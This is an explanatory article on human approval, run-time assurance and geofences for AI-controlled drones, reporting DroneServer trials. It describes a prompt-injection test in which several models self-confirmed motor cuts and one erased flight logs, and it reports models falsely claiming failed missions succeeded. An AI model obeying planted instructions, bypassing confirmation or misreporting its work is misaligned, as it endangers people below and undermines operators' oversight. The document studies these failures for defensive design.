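# Human Approval and Geofences as Safety Checks on AI-Controlled Drones and Robots

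## How an AI agent's command reaches a drone or robot

Engineers now connect language models, which are programs that read and write text, to drones and robots through software tools. An operator can type a request in ordinary words, and the model can turn it into commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point". A model that picks an action, receives the result and picks again is usually called an AI agent. Models sometimes misread a request, make up a value, or follow instructions that somebody else has planted in their input (an attack known as prompt injection), so engineers put checks between the model and the machine. Some checks are automatic, meaning that a fixed software rule allows or refuses the command without involving a person or an AI model. One example is the geofence, a boundary stored in software that a vehicle may not cross. Other checks are approval gates, where a command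 waits until a person allows or refuses it.

The published systems are mostly research prototypes, and many fly only in simulation. *AerialClaw* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can patrol a list of points, look around at each and write a report. *SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) arranges up to thirty simulated drones into shapes on command. A few projects use real aircraft. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a drone searches an outdoor site for a victim while avoiding no-fly zones. In Mariano's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Toward Context-aware LLM-driven UAVs*, a small indoor quadcopter looks for an apple. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes quadcopters flown in netted cages with DroneServer, a command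 server that offers the same flight tools to many models. All of these real flights stayed in a room, a cage or a marked-out test site.

### From a request to the motors

When a farmer asks a drone agent to "survey the north field", the request first goes to a host application, the program that runs the conversation with the model. The application sends the request to the model with a list of the available tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, each tool has a name, a description in words and a schema that lists its inputs.

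The model decides what the request means, including which piece of land is the north field, where its corners are, how high the drone should fly and in what order it should cover the rows. If there is a map tool, the model can call it to find the corners. Otherwise it has to take them from something the operator supplied, or guess. It then outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text with a tool's name and the values for it, such as a latitude, a longitude and a height of 30 metres. The model does not steer. In Ramos Silva and Burke's design, it does not estimate the aircraft's position or run any control loop, and its only view of the flight is the telemetry it requests, which is data the vehicle reports about itself, such as position, height, speed and battery level.

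The tool call goes to a command server, software between the model and the vehicle that can refuse commands. If the server accepts the call, it translates the call into messages for the autopilot, the onboard software that keeps the drone stable, estimates its position and carries out flight commands. The two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, both use a message format called MAVLink, in which a command consists of an identifying number and up to seven parameters. The autopilot acknowledges each command, and the sender repeats the command if it receives no acknowledgement.

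In MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, "accepted" means that the command is valid and the autopilot will attempt it; the drone may not have moved yet. A height also needs a reference, since 30 metres above the take-off point and 30 metres above sea level can be very different heights, but one of MAVLink's two command formats has no field for it.

The autopilot then works out how to reach the target. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows a chain of nested loops. The outermost compares the estimated position with the target and sets a velocity. The velocity loop sets an acceleration, which the software converts into thrust and a tilt of the airframe. The attitude loop turns the tilt into a rate of rotation, and the rate loop turns that into commands for the motors. ArduPilot's last step is "motor mixing", which *Copter Attitude Control* describes as converting roll, pitch, yaw and throttle values into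 an output for each motor. The loops work the same way even if the target was a model's guess.

Telemetry travels back up the chain, the model receives it as text, and the next turn begins. Systems differ in how often they repeat this loop. Li and colleagues have the model choose one skill at a time and receive the result before choosing the next. In *PEACE*, Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026) call the model once for a complete plan and call it again only when a step fails. A complete plan is easier to check because a person can read it and software can test it against rules before takeoff. But the plan reflects conditions at the time it was written, and Uysal and colleagues concede that their approach is brittle when things move during the mission. Step-by-step control can respond to such changes, but it produces many more decisions to check.

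Other models map camera images and words directly to motion. Uysal and colleagues consider these hard to audit against explicit limits because the possible actions are encoded in the network's weights, with no list of commands to inspect.

Commands reach ground robots through much the same chain, though the parts have different names. The Robot Operating System, a common software framework, often carries the messages, and a motion controller controls the wheels, legs or arms, as the autopilot does a drone's rotors.

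### In the loop and on the loop

So far no person appears in the path once the farmer has typed the request. Designers can add one in two ways.

"Human in the loop" means that the machine does not act until a person approves. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020), in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, studied this arrangement at NASA with drone pilots flying a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone. When another aircraft came dangerously close, collision-avoidance software calculated a new heading or altitude, and the control station loaded it. The drone followed it only after the pilot clicked "Send". The pilot had five seconds to respond to the first instruction and two and a half seconds for each later one.

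"Human on the loop" means the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. When Ramos Silva and Burke let models fly real quadcopters, a safety pilot stood by with a kill switch. This radio control stops the motors without going through the model or the command server.

In practice, the two arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If the pilot in the NASA simulator isn't paying attention, the drone stays on its collision course, while inattention at the cage leaves the model in command. Neither default is safe in every situation, and designers can mix the two. Li and colleagues require human approval only for critical commands. A survey drone might likewise need permission to take off and then fly its rows while a person watches. Both arrangements also depend on the person noticing that something is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept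 a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, makes that less likely.

### How fast each part works

ArduPilot's attitude loop normally runs 400 times a second, making one correction every 2.5 milliseconds, according to ArduPilot's *Aggressive Rate Loop Tuning*; recent versions can approach 4,000 a second. PX4's innermost loop runs 800 times a second by default, according to Grob and Bresciani's slides on its control software. The model and the person are far slower. The last column below shows how far a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel in the meantime.

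| Step | Time | Distance at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes a whole plan (Mariano) | about 41 s, or 20 s when it can reuse a stored routine | 200 to 410 m |
| Pilot's deadline to send a first avoidance manoeuvre (Smith and colleagues) | 5 s | 50 m |
| Model completes one turn (Ramos Silva and Burke) | 0.6 to 3.1 s at the median, depending on the model | 6 to 31 m |
| Autopilot corrects the drone's attitude (ArduPilot) | 2.5 ms | 2.5 cm |
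| Command server checks one call (Ramos Silva and Burke) | 0.12 ms at the median | about 1 mm |

The medians understate how long the model can take, because a turn has no upper limit and a cloud service can stall. Shibu and colleagues measured average planning times of roughly 34 to 50 seconds, with outliers above 100. Designers can shorten the wait by giving the model less to write. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a system called TypeFly that gets the model's output in under half a second by restricting it to a tiny drone language. Mariano uses the same language, but planning still takes tens of seconds because the model also works through images, memory and spatial limits.

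Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that no function with a deadline should depend on the model. In their system, an emergency stop requested by the model takes at least one turn, and a motor cut takes two. Shibu and colleagues apply the same idea by running a separate safety filter beneath the model. The filter adjusts the drones' velocities twenty times a second to keep them apart, even while the model is still generating its next set of positions.

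The 0.12 milliseconds is the time the server needs to check a new command, not the time needed to stop a drone. A drone already flying the wrong way on an earlier command keeps flying until something intervenes.

### Why a wrong physical action is different

People can often reverse an agent's mistake in an office program by restoring a deleted file from backup or undoing a bad edit, though they may not be able to reverse a payment or a sent email. They can't undo the harm when a drone hits someone. They also have less time to correct a drone's mistake than a bad edit, because a drone heading for a power line keeps moving while they decide what to do.

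Blocking a bank transfer leaves the money where it was, but a drone in flight keeps using its battery after a check blocks a command, and that command may have been the one to bring it home. A common fallback is to hold position, which the drones of Shibu and colleagues do when the model's service times out or returns malformed output. This gives a multirotor some time, but a fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it has to circle or land.

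A check should therefore not treat all commands alike. Ramos Silva and Burke never require confirmation for an emergency landing or a return to the launch point. When telemetry is out of date, their server refuses commands that start motion or add energy but still allows commands that recover the aircraft.

The four kinds of unsafe action are leaving the permitted area, hitting people, hitting other aircraft, and cutting the motors in flight. Leaving the permitted area is the easiest to write a rule for, since a point is either inside the boundary or outside it. Collisions are harder because people and aircraft move, and a route that was clear at approval may not be clear a minute later. Cutting the motors is routine after landing, so a check needs to establish whether the drone is airborne. Even in flight, there are rare emergencies in which bringing the drone down at once is the right choice.

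Acting on false data is the hardest of the four to catch, because the command may look sensible. In spoofing, an attacker sends false satellite signals that make the receiver compute a wrong position. Prompt injection can give the model a false instruction. Even without an attacker, a model that mistakes "accepted" for "arrived" will send its next command too soon. False data also weakens the protection against the other three kinds, since a geofence that relies on a wrong position will let the drone leave the permitted area.

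### Where a check can sit

The earliest place for a safety check is inside the model, through its training or its instructions. Shibu and colleagues, for example, tell the model to keep every target at least half a metre above the ground. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add and can prevent the model from writing a bad command, but the model isn't guaranteed to follow it, and injected text arrives through the same input. The search-and-rescue project instead has the model translate the request into a logical formula that requires the drone to stay out of every no-fly zone throughout a sixty-second mission. A separate planner then finds a route that satisfies the formula. This is more reliable, although a mistranslated request would give the planner the wrong rule.

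The command server can check every call against fixed rules. Li and colleagues use a list of permitted skills, limits on the values and a geofence. Uysal and colleagues check a height band and a horizontal boundary around the take-off point. Because these checks are purely geometric, engineers can verify them without knowing anything about the model. However, a server can check only the commands that pass through it, and Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that a command from a second ground station would bypass theirs.

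The autopilot sits closest to the motors and keeps working when the link to the ground fails. It can enforce its own geofence and speed limits, and it can trigger failsafes, which are automatic actions such as landing or returning home when something goes wrong. PX4, for example, caps the velocity that its position loop can command, however distant the target. But an autopilot works with coordinates, so it can't tell the north field from the neighbour's.

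A person can judge whether a command should be carried out, which is the main argument for requiring approval before the action. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate every tool's inputs but only recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, so an application can leave the person out and still conform.

The last place for a check is with a person who holds a kill switch or is ready to take over the controls during the action. A kill switch with its own radio link works even if the model, the server and the network have all failed, but it also makes the aircraft fall. Ramos Silva and Burke flew inside a net under a three-metre ceiling, where a fall was tolerable. Using the switch over a crowd could injure people.

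## Placing automatic checks between the model and the vehicle

Nobody can currently prove that a language model will always issue safe commands. Its output varies from run to run and, as Ramos Silva and Burke point out, there is no formal definition of a correct answer to a plain-language request. Before language models existed, aviation engineers faced much the same problem with software too complex to verify by the usual methods. One response, called run-time assurance, was to leave the complex software unproven and add a simple system around it that can stop it.

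### Run-time assurance

Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe through design-time assurance, which means examining each component before it flies, more rigorously where a failure could do more harm. Run-time assurance monitors the component while it operates and takes over if it misbehaves.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal and to a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha argued that good performance and safety can come from different software. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a simpler one, which engineers can verify, protects the system when the complex one goes wrong. The simple controller may fly less well, but it has to be safe everywhere the complex one operates.

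The standards body ASTM turned this into an architecture for drones in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), whose designation is F3269. The unproven part is the "complex function", a category broad enough to include a language model. Four proven parts surround it:

- The input manager checks incoming data before the other parts use it.
- The safety monitor compares the behaviour of the complex function, or of the whole aircraft, with set limits.
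- The switch determines whose output reaches the aircraft.
- The recovery function provides a safe alternative, such as a climb away from the ground.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches its limit. Suppose a drone must never rise above 120 metres and can climb at 5 metres per second. If detecting the problem, switching over and stopping the climb take two seconds together, the drone may rise another 10 metres, so the monitor has to step in at 110 metres or lower. ASTM calls the inner limit the trigger threshold and the outer one the predefined bounds. A drone that crosses the threshold but stays within the bounds is in recovery. If it crosses the bounds, the run-time assurance has failed. If the threshold is set too cautiously, the monitor will raise false alarms.

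ASTM also defines where the protection applies. If D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect a problem, and D_RF is the set in which at least one recovery function can deal with it, the protected set is their overlap:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

A monitor that detects a drone drifting towards a wall is little use indoors if the drone can recover only by flying home using satellite positioning. ASTM requires designers to keep the system inside the protected set.

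The standard's main worked example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. The complex function is the human pilot, who is licensed but may be disoriented or unconscious. The pilot flies until impact is imminent, then an autopilot takes over, steers away from the ground and hands control back. The method works the same way when the unproven part is software.

ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. The choice of model for an AI-controlled drone therefore still matters, even with good checks. If the model keeps sending forbidden commands, the drone may never leave the permitted area, but it will use up its battery without finishing the job.

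### Keeping the monitor out of the model's reach

ASTM's switch responds only to the monitor, so the complex function can't select itself. The complex function's output passes through the input manager before the monitor checks it. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers must keep unproven data from corrupting the monitor.

A monitor for a language model must apply a rule that gives the same result whatever the model writes. An instruction to the model therefore doesn't count as a monitor, and neither does a limit that the model can change. Many drone tool sets let the model write autopilot settings, which may include the height limit. The monitor also needs data from the vehicle, because it can't rely on the model's account of the flight.

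### Sorting commands by danger

A monitor that refused every command would block the dangerous ones, but it would also stop the drone from landing. DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke's command server, therefore gives each command a tier based on how dangerous it is. In simplified form, a designer has three choices.

| Treatment | Examples from DroneServer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | Land; return to the launch point; ordinary moves within the limits | Delay may add danger, or the command carries little risk |
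| Ask first | Cut the motors; disarm in the air; erase the logs; change a safety-related setting | Occasionally right, but difficult or impossible to undo |
| Refuse always | Fly to a point outside the geofence; climb above the ceiling | Never acceptable in this operation |

A command can't be classified by its name alone. "Fly to this point" is an ordinary command if the point is 60 metres away and a forbidden one if it lies outside the fence. DroneServer's emergency stop can land the drone, bring it home or cut its motors, depending on the mode. The motor-cutting mode originally ran without confirmation, although a separate command that was just as dangerous required it. Ramos Silva and Burke later corrected this.

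No check should block a recovery command such as landing. This includes the rate limit, which caps how many commands a client can send in a short time. If landing requests counted towards the limit, a model that had reached it through failed attempts at something else could not land the vehicle. DroneServer never applies the limit to an emergency landing or return. ASTM similarly requires that a recovery function's output be available when the monitor selects it.

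DroneServer also blocks a call if the checks themselves suffer an internal error. That is sensible for a take-off, since the drone stays on the ground, but if the same error blocked a landing, it could keep the drone in the air. The autopilot's failsafes and the pilot's radio control therefore have to work without the server.

Asking for confirmation before acting also has a weakness, since it helps only if whoever answers can say no. DroneServer sends its confirmation requests to the model.

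### One command through DroneServer

DroneServer gives a model 98 tools, and every call goes through the same sequence of checks. In one test mission, the operator asks for a flight to a point 50 kilometres away, far outside the fence. The table shows how the checks handle such a command, assuming normal height and speed.

| Check, in order | Condition for passing | Flight to a point 50 km away |
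|---|---|---|
| Client identity | The program has logged in and has permission to send commands | Passes |
| Vehicle state | The vehicle's current state allows the command | Passes |
| Danger tier | None; this step classifies the command | Ordinary movement |
| Rate limit | The client has not sent too many commands | Passes |
| Confirmation code | A destructive command carries a valid code | No code needed |
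| Bounds | Height, speed and coordinates are within fixed limits | Passes |
| Geofence | The target is inside the boundary | Refused |
| Preconditions | The vehicle is ready for this particular command | Not reached |

The server then sends nothing to the autopilot. It returns the ID of the broken rule and a remedy to the model, which can choose another point or tell the operator that the flight isn't possible. Models often used these replies well. The server rejected at least one command in 27 of the core trials on routine missions, and the model still completed the mission in 22 of those 27 trials.

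The server rejects any command that violates the bounds or the geofence, even if the command has a valid confirmation code. It also checks every uploaded mission plan against the geofence, so a model can't avoid the check by putting a forbidden point in the middle of a longer route.

ASTM's monitor hands control to a recovery function, whereas DroneServer mostly refuses the command and leaves the aircraft doing what it was already doing. In a test flight with a real quadcopter, a script commanded a target 30 metres outside the fence. The server refused, and the aircraft held its position and later landed normally. Refusing a command would not have stopped wind from pushing the drone towards the fence, however. The server intervenes on its own only when it is managing a complete mission, during which it polls the vehicle about every two seconds. Otherwise, a fence in the autopilot has to deal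 with drift.

### Did the fence hold?

In the core trials, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each flew eight missions five times on ArduPilot and five times on PX4. The eleven include one model counted twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The aircraft were simulated, but the autopilot software was real. The core trials produced 863 scored runs, and further trials with small models on a laptop, models from more providers, a map service, a long survey and real quadcopters brought the total to 1,037. Ramos Silva and Burke judged each run from telemetry, the server's log and a recording of the messages to the autopilot, none of which the model could alter.

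The mission to a point 50 kilometres away accounted for 110 of the core trials, and no aircraft left the fence. In 48 of them the model declined the request and sent no command, so those trials tested only the model. In the other 62 the model issued forbidden commands, and the server refused every one. These 62 trials show that the models could not be relied on to keep the aircraft inside the fence, though they do not prove that the server never fails.

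Ramos Silva and Burke also flew the same mission through MAVLinkMCP, the open-source server they had developed their own from. MAVLinkMCP has no geofence, and the aircraft left the permitted zone in 9 of 30 trials. This is the most direct evidence that their server's geofence made a difference, but the comparison is small and covers only one mission.

The geofence also worked with much weaker models, because a fixed limit gives the same protection however capable the model is. Two small models running on a laptop failed six of their eight missions, but the server still rejected their out-of-bounds commands.

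### A confirmation code is not a second opinion

Ramos Silva and Burke used the prompt-injection mission to test two kinds of check against the same attack. They planted text in the model's input telling it to cut the motors and take other harmful actions, including climbing far above the permitted height.

The altitude limit blocked the climb whenever a model commanded it, but cutting the motors was in the ask-first class. When a model requested it, the server replied with a warning that explained the consequence and included a random one-time code. The code worked only briefly and only for the same client, command and values. If the model repeated the request with the code, the server cut the motors without any person having seen the warning.

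Most of the core models did not carry out a destructive command. With reasoning turned off, Grok 4.20 returned the code and cut the motors in all ten trials, and it also erased the flight logs in six. With reasoning turned on, it refused every time. Reasoning did not prevent this in every model, since outside the core trials a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters returned the code and cut the motors, as did a model with 4 billion. In one further trial, GPT-5.2 used the emergency stop's motor-cutting mode, which did not yet require a code.

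In the core trials the aircraft was on the ground with its motors already off, so nothing moved. In flight, the same exchange could have made the aircraft fall. The server's warning even included an instruction not to confirm a request that came from text the model was reading.

The confirmation check rejected forged and repeated confirmations, including codes that models made up, and it can catch a single accidental call. It can't stop a model that keeps following the planted instruction, because the server gives that model what it needs to pass the check. The altitude limit, by contrast, rejects a forbidden height no matter what the model sends.

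A manipulated model might also be able to confirm changes to safety-related autopilot settings, which go through the same kind of confirmation as motor cuts. That is a good reason for DroneServer to keep its own fence separate from the autopilot's. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that confirmation should come from a person, through a channel that the model can neither read nor write, but they have not built such a channel.

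### What models reported after failed flights

Of the 1,037 scored trials, 124 failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator that the mission had succeeded. One model reported that the aircraft was 1,209 metres from the launch point and declared the mission complete in the same message.

Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts. In 5 cases, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. In 23 more, it had sent a true message that was easy to misread, usually "success" for a movement command that the autopilot had accepted but not finished. In the remaining 34, nothing from the server supported the model's claim.

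The server can fix part of the problem by keeping "accepted" separate from "arrived" and reporting completion from telemetry. Better messages may not be enough to prevent the 34 unsupported claims, so the operator also needs a status display that does not come through the model. An operator who believes a false report may walk up to a drone that is still flying or send it on another mission.

The models were also poor at timing. One mission required a hover of about ten seconds, but the hover was within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 core trials. The models have no clock and can let time pass only by making another tool call. The headline results depend heavily on whether the length of the hover is counted. If it is ignored, eight of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on ArduPilot and seven did so on PX4. If the hover has to be the right length, those numbers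 fall to one on ArduPilot and three on PX4.

A simple script using the same tools did better. It passed all eight core missions on ArduPilot and, after Ramos Silva and Burke fixed faults in their server, all 40 of its runs on PX4. It was also faster, and its timing was exact. For a survey with a known route, leaving the model out of the flight may be safer than any check on it. The model is more useful when the task isn't fixed in advance. In one mission, it had to look up the nearest hospital on a map service, fly there and return, and it passed 37 of 51 trials.

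Only three of nine long flights passed with a model in charge. In a separate test, a script gave a survey mission to the server, which completed the 37.8-minute flight even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. A server that holds the mission can thus keep a flight going while the program that started it is disconnected.

### How far to trust the DroneServer results

Ramos Silva and Burke wrote and ran all the tests, including 29 cases of attack and misuse. People who design a system tend to test the failures they have thought of, and no independent group has attacked this one. There is also no formal proof that the checks work.

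The real flights provide little evidence about operation in the open. Of the 27 scored trials on two small quadcopters, 25 passed. The aircraft stayed in their netted cages and flew at no more than 2 metres per second. Only one prompt-injection trial used a real aircraft, and the model refused.

The scoring rules and the server code changed during the work, mostly in ways that made passing easier. For example, the final rules counted a drone as having arrived if it came within 20 metres of its target, but the limit during the flights was 15 metres. Under the stricter limit, 127 trials fail instead of 124. Ramos Silva and Burke also replaced some failed trials with new flights after fixing faults, but did not replace any that had passed. Of 49 failed PX4 trials, 22 passed when flown again. Since the models vary from run to run, some would probably have passed on a second attempt without any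 fix. They acknowledge this and describe the affected rates as upper estimates.

These changes mainly affect how often models completed their missions. They matter less for the fence result, because Ramos Silva and Burke report that no command sent through DroneServer took an aircraft out of its permitted zone in any test. That result depends instead on other assumptions, since the fence is two-dimensional and the server has to receive correct telemetry.

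A simple monitor is easier to get right than a language model, but it still has to be checked for bugs. Besides the unguarded emergency-stop mode, Ramos Silva and Burke found a faulty ceiling check in the safety layer that could have hidden a geofence breach. They fixed both on 19 August 2026, eight days after the first scored trial, so some trials ran with the faulty code.

### Changing a command instead of refusing it

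*PEACE*, the planning agent by Uysal and colleagues, also checks every movement command before it reaches the autopilot. If the target is outside the horizontal boundary, the software aborts the command and reports a failure to the planner, which may replan a limited number of times. If the height is outside the permitted band, the software changes it to the nearest permitted value, which is called clamping, and carries on.

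Clamping lets a mission continue after a small error. If the model commands 31 metres under a 30-metre ceiling, flying at 30 is probably what the operator would want. The risk is that the drone carries out a command that neither the model nor the operator gave. Suppose the model sets a height of 60 metres to clear a 50-metre mast, and the ceiling is 40. Clamping keeps the drone below the ceiling but sends it towards the mast, whereas rejecting the command would have made the planner find another route. Clamping therefore seems reasonable for small corrections, provided the software reports each change to the planner, but a large difference suggests that the plan itself is wrong.

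Refusals have a downside in *PEACE* too, because an aborted call can make the whole mission fail. Uysal and colleagues treat this as intended behaviour. They also found that when a mission's steps depend on one another, an undetected failure in one can spread to the rest. A boundary check can't catch such a failure, since every later target may still lie inside the boundary.

The evidence is much thinner than for DroneServer. Uysal and colleagues compiled 108 requests, eight of them designed to violate a safety rule, and ran the system in simulation. They describe the kinds of failure they saw but give no pass rates, and they call the experiments preliminary. *PEACE* is a useful second example of the design, but it doesn't show how often the design works.

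### What European guidance would allow

In June 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. The nonbinding draft extends EASA's earlier guidance to "advanced automation", which EASA (2026) describes in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities as operation with little or no human intervention in real time.

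According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft would treat a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component whose design the user can't control. It would allow the model to perform only functions at development assurance level D or below, and to contribute to no hazard worse than a slight degradation. A function's level sets how rigorously engineers must develop it, based on the harm its failure could cause, and D is the lowest level with any requirements.

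Under these rules, a model could still turn an operator's request into a route, but only if something else prevented a bad route from causing serious harm. Ramos Silva and Burke say that any safety claim for an operational version of their design would have to be based on a properly assured monitor and a properly assured means of stopping the aircraft, not on the model. Their current monitor and means of stopping the aircraft are not properly assured. Nagarajan and colleagues explain why assuring them would take considerable work. Run-time assurance allows a complex function, such as the model, to be unproven only if the monitor and the recovery function meet the assurance level that the complex function's job demands.

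For its highest level of automation, the draft describes an oversight system that is independent of the AI in both function and technology. It monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft, explains that in one form of this level, 3A, a person can step in remotely when alerted, while in the other, 3B, no person is involved. Ramos Silva and Burke think DroneServer would most likely belong in 3A, but their server does not alert anyone. If an attacker took control of the model and used it to send repeated forbidden commands, the server would refuse them, but the operator might not know.

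EASA warns in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks for a workable role for that person, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

The rules are still developing. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation. Ramos Silva and Burke found no published aviation standard for assuring AI. The first one due was still a draft in November 2026, and it covers only a narrower kind of machine learning that does not change in service. Run-time monitoring may not satisfy regulators by itself. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found no single method, including monitoring, to be enough at every level of risk.

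For small drones, authorities usually assess the risk of a particular operation instead of certifying the aircraft type. An operator would therefore have to show that the checks are adequate for the place, the height and the people below. Ramos Silva and Burke say that DroneServer would need such an assessment before flying outside a cage.

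## Setting and enforcing a geofence

DroneServer's geofence rejected every forbidden target in its trials, but checking targets is not enough to keep a drone inside the permitted area. The drone can still leave on its way to a permitted target, or because it is flying too fast to stop in time.

### The boundary and the path

The simplest geofence is a cylinder around the take-off point, with a maximum distance and a maximum height. Operators who need another shape can draw a polygon on a map. ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences* describes polygons with up to 70 corners, which operators can combine with circles. The drone must stay inside inclusion areas and out of exclusion areas. Operators can also set a minimum height, which the autopilot has to ignore during landing.

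To check whether a drone is inside a circular geofence, software compares the drone's distance from the centre with the radius. For a polygon, a common method is to draw a straight line outwards from the drone in any direction and count how often it crosses the boundary. The drone is inside if the count is odd. Suppose the north-east quarter of a square field belongs to a neighbour, leaving an L-shaped permitted area. A line running due east from the middle of the north-west quarter crosses the boundary once, so a drone there is inside. A line running due west from the middle of the neighbour's quarter crosses it twice, so a drone there is outside.

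This test isn't enough for a moving drone. Suppose the drone is 50 metres east and 180 metres north of the field's south-west corner, and the model sends it to a point 180 metres east and 50 metres north. Both points are inside the field, but the straight line between them crosses about 42 metres of the neighbour's land. To catch this, the software must also test whether the path crosses any edge of the polygon. If it does, a planner can route the drone around the bend through an added point near the south-west corner.

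According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, PX4 can check every leg of an uploaded mission against the geofence if the flight controller supports this, but it checks only the target of a single "go to" command. An agent that chooses one step at a time relies heavily on single commands, so it gets the weaker check. PX4 will still respond when the drone crosses the boundary, but by then the drone is over the neighbour's land. A command server can make up for this by also checking the path to the target.

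Autopilots also differ in how they combine areas. PX4 accepts a position that is inside any one inclusion area and outside every exclusion area. By default, ArduPilot requires the drone to be inside all the inclusion areas at once, although a setting changes this. If an operator draws two separate fields as two inclusion areas, PX4 allows the drone to fly in either field, but ArduPilot's default does not allow it to fly in either.

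### How much room a drone needs to stop

A drone can't stop instantly, so it has to start responding at an inner boundary, like ASTM's trigger threshold, before it reaches the outer one. The distance between the two boundaries has three parts.

During the delay *t* between reaching the inner boundary and starting to brake, a drone at speed *v* covers *v* × *t*. If it then brakes at a constant rate *a*, it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is half of *v*, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*). Finally, the drone may be closer to the boundary than its position estimate indicates, by up to the position error *e*. The margin is therefore:

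margin = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *e*

For a drone flying at 15 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second, braking of 3 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, this gives 15 + 37.5 + 5 = 57.5 metres.

In a square field 200 metres on each side, a margin of 57.5 metres leaves the drone an inner square of 85 metres, or about 18% of the area. At 5 metres per second, the margin falls to about 14 metres and the drone can use 74% of the field. Flying slowly near the edge is usually the simplest way to recover the space. Shortening the delay also helps. If a server polls the vehicle every two seconds, as DroneServer does during a mission, a fast drone could travel 30 metres between readings.

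The formula gives a minimum, since a drone needs time to tilt before it brakes fully. PX4 recommends at least *v*²/(2*a*) for multirotors, plus an allowance for this delay, the gradual build-up of braking, a tailwind and position error. A fixed-wing aircraft has to turn instead of stopping, so it needs at least its turning radius. At 15 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, that is about 40 metres before any allowance for delay or error.

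The development version of PX4 includes a boundary of this kind, called the "contingency geofence", inside the ordinary geofence. The contingency geofence is off by default and works only horizontally, so an operator who wants a margin below the height limit has to lower that limit by hand.

An alternative is to predict the breach from the drone's current motion. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists an older, experimental setting that does this. In *False Geofence Trigger*, a discussion on PX4's forum, a user reported that the fence triggered during hard acceleration, before the drone reached it. The user suspected that the prediction was the cause and noted that a false trigger is a serious problem if the response is to shut the aircraft down.

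The margin for an exclusion area goes outside it. ArduPilot advises operators of fixed-wing aircraft to draw fences significantly larger than what they are protecting, because the aircraft also needs room to carry out its response. A fence that keeps a drone inside can be too small for the drone to stop in. ArduPilot recommends a minimum radius of 30 metres, but the drone in the example couldn't stop within that distance even if it began braking at the centre.

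### Server, autopilot or manufacturer

Designers can put a geofence in the command server or the autopilot, and some manufacturers have built their own into the drone and its app.

| Location | What the software checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Command server | The target of each command, before the drone moves | Drift in the wind; commands sent by another route |
| Autopilot | The drone's estimated position during flight, whoever is flying | A breach until it has happened, unless there is an inner boundary |
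| Manufacturer's drone and app | The drone's position on the manufacturer's map of restricted areas | Boundaries specific to the job; restrictions missing from the map |

The server is the best place to enforce a job's boundary, because it can reject a command and return the reason, so the model can try again. The autopilot's fence covers more situations. According to PX4's *Geofence*, it applies in every flight mode, including manual, so it still works if the server fails or a person takes over. PX4 also rejects a new fence that excludes the take-off point, or one that a drone already in the air would immediately breach.

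A manufacturer's map can include an airport that the operator has forgotten about, while the other two include it only if somebody enters it. But the manufacturer's map can't include the edge of the north field. The three do different jobs, and an AI-controlled drone in the open needs at least the first two.

ArduPilot's *GeoFencing* explains that an operator can turn off the autopilot's fence with a radio switch or with one MAVLink command from a ground station. A tool that lets a model send any MAVLink command therefore lets the model turn off the fence. The server should always refuse that command and any change to the fence's settings.

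### What the drone does at the boundary

Autopilots offer several responses to a breach, and each can make things worse in the wrong place.

| Response | Suitable when | Makes things worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | A pilot is watching and has time to take over | Nobody is watching, and the drone keeps going |
| Hold | A multirotor has battery left and clear air around it | It hovers in the path of another aircraft or runs down its battery |
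| Return | The route home is clear and permitted | The route crosses a forbidden area, or the climb leads into other traffic |
| Land | The ground below is clear | There is water, a road or a crowd below |
| Cut the motors | Flying on would be more dangerous than a crash | People are below |

A warning needs the largest margin because a person has to react to it. If the pilot in the example takes five seconds, the drone covers 75 metres before it starts to brake, and the margin grows from 57.5 to 117.5 metres.

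Holding works well for a multirotor that stops inside the outer boundary. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle, and part of the circle may lie outside that boundary. If the autopilot treated the crossing as a new breach and started a new circle there, the aircraft would move further out. The development version of PX4 avoids this by keeping the original circle when both boundaries have "hold" as their response.

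The shortest way home may take a drone outside the permitted area. The drone maker WISPR Systems warns its customers that if the direct line home crosses the fence, a returning drone will cross it too, report a breach and keep flying. In the L-shaped field, a drone that took off at the eastern end would fly home from the northern end over the neighbour's land. The development version of PX4 plans a return route that avoids crossing the fence. An operator whose autopilot can't do this should choose a take-off point from which a straight line to any part of the area stays inside the fence.

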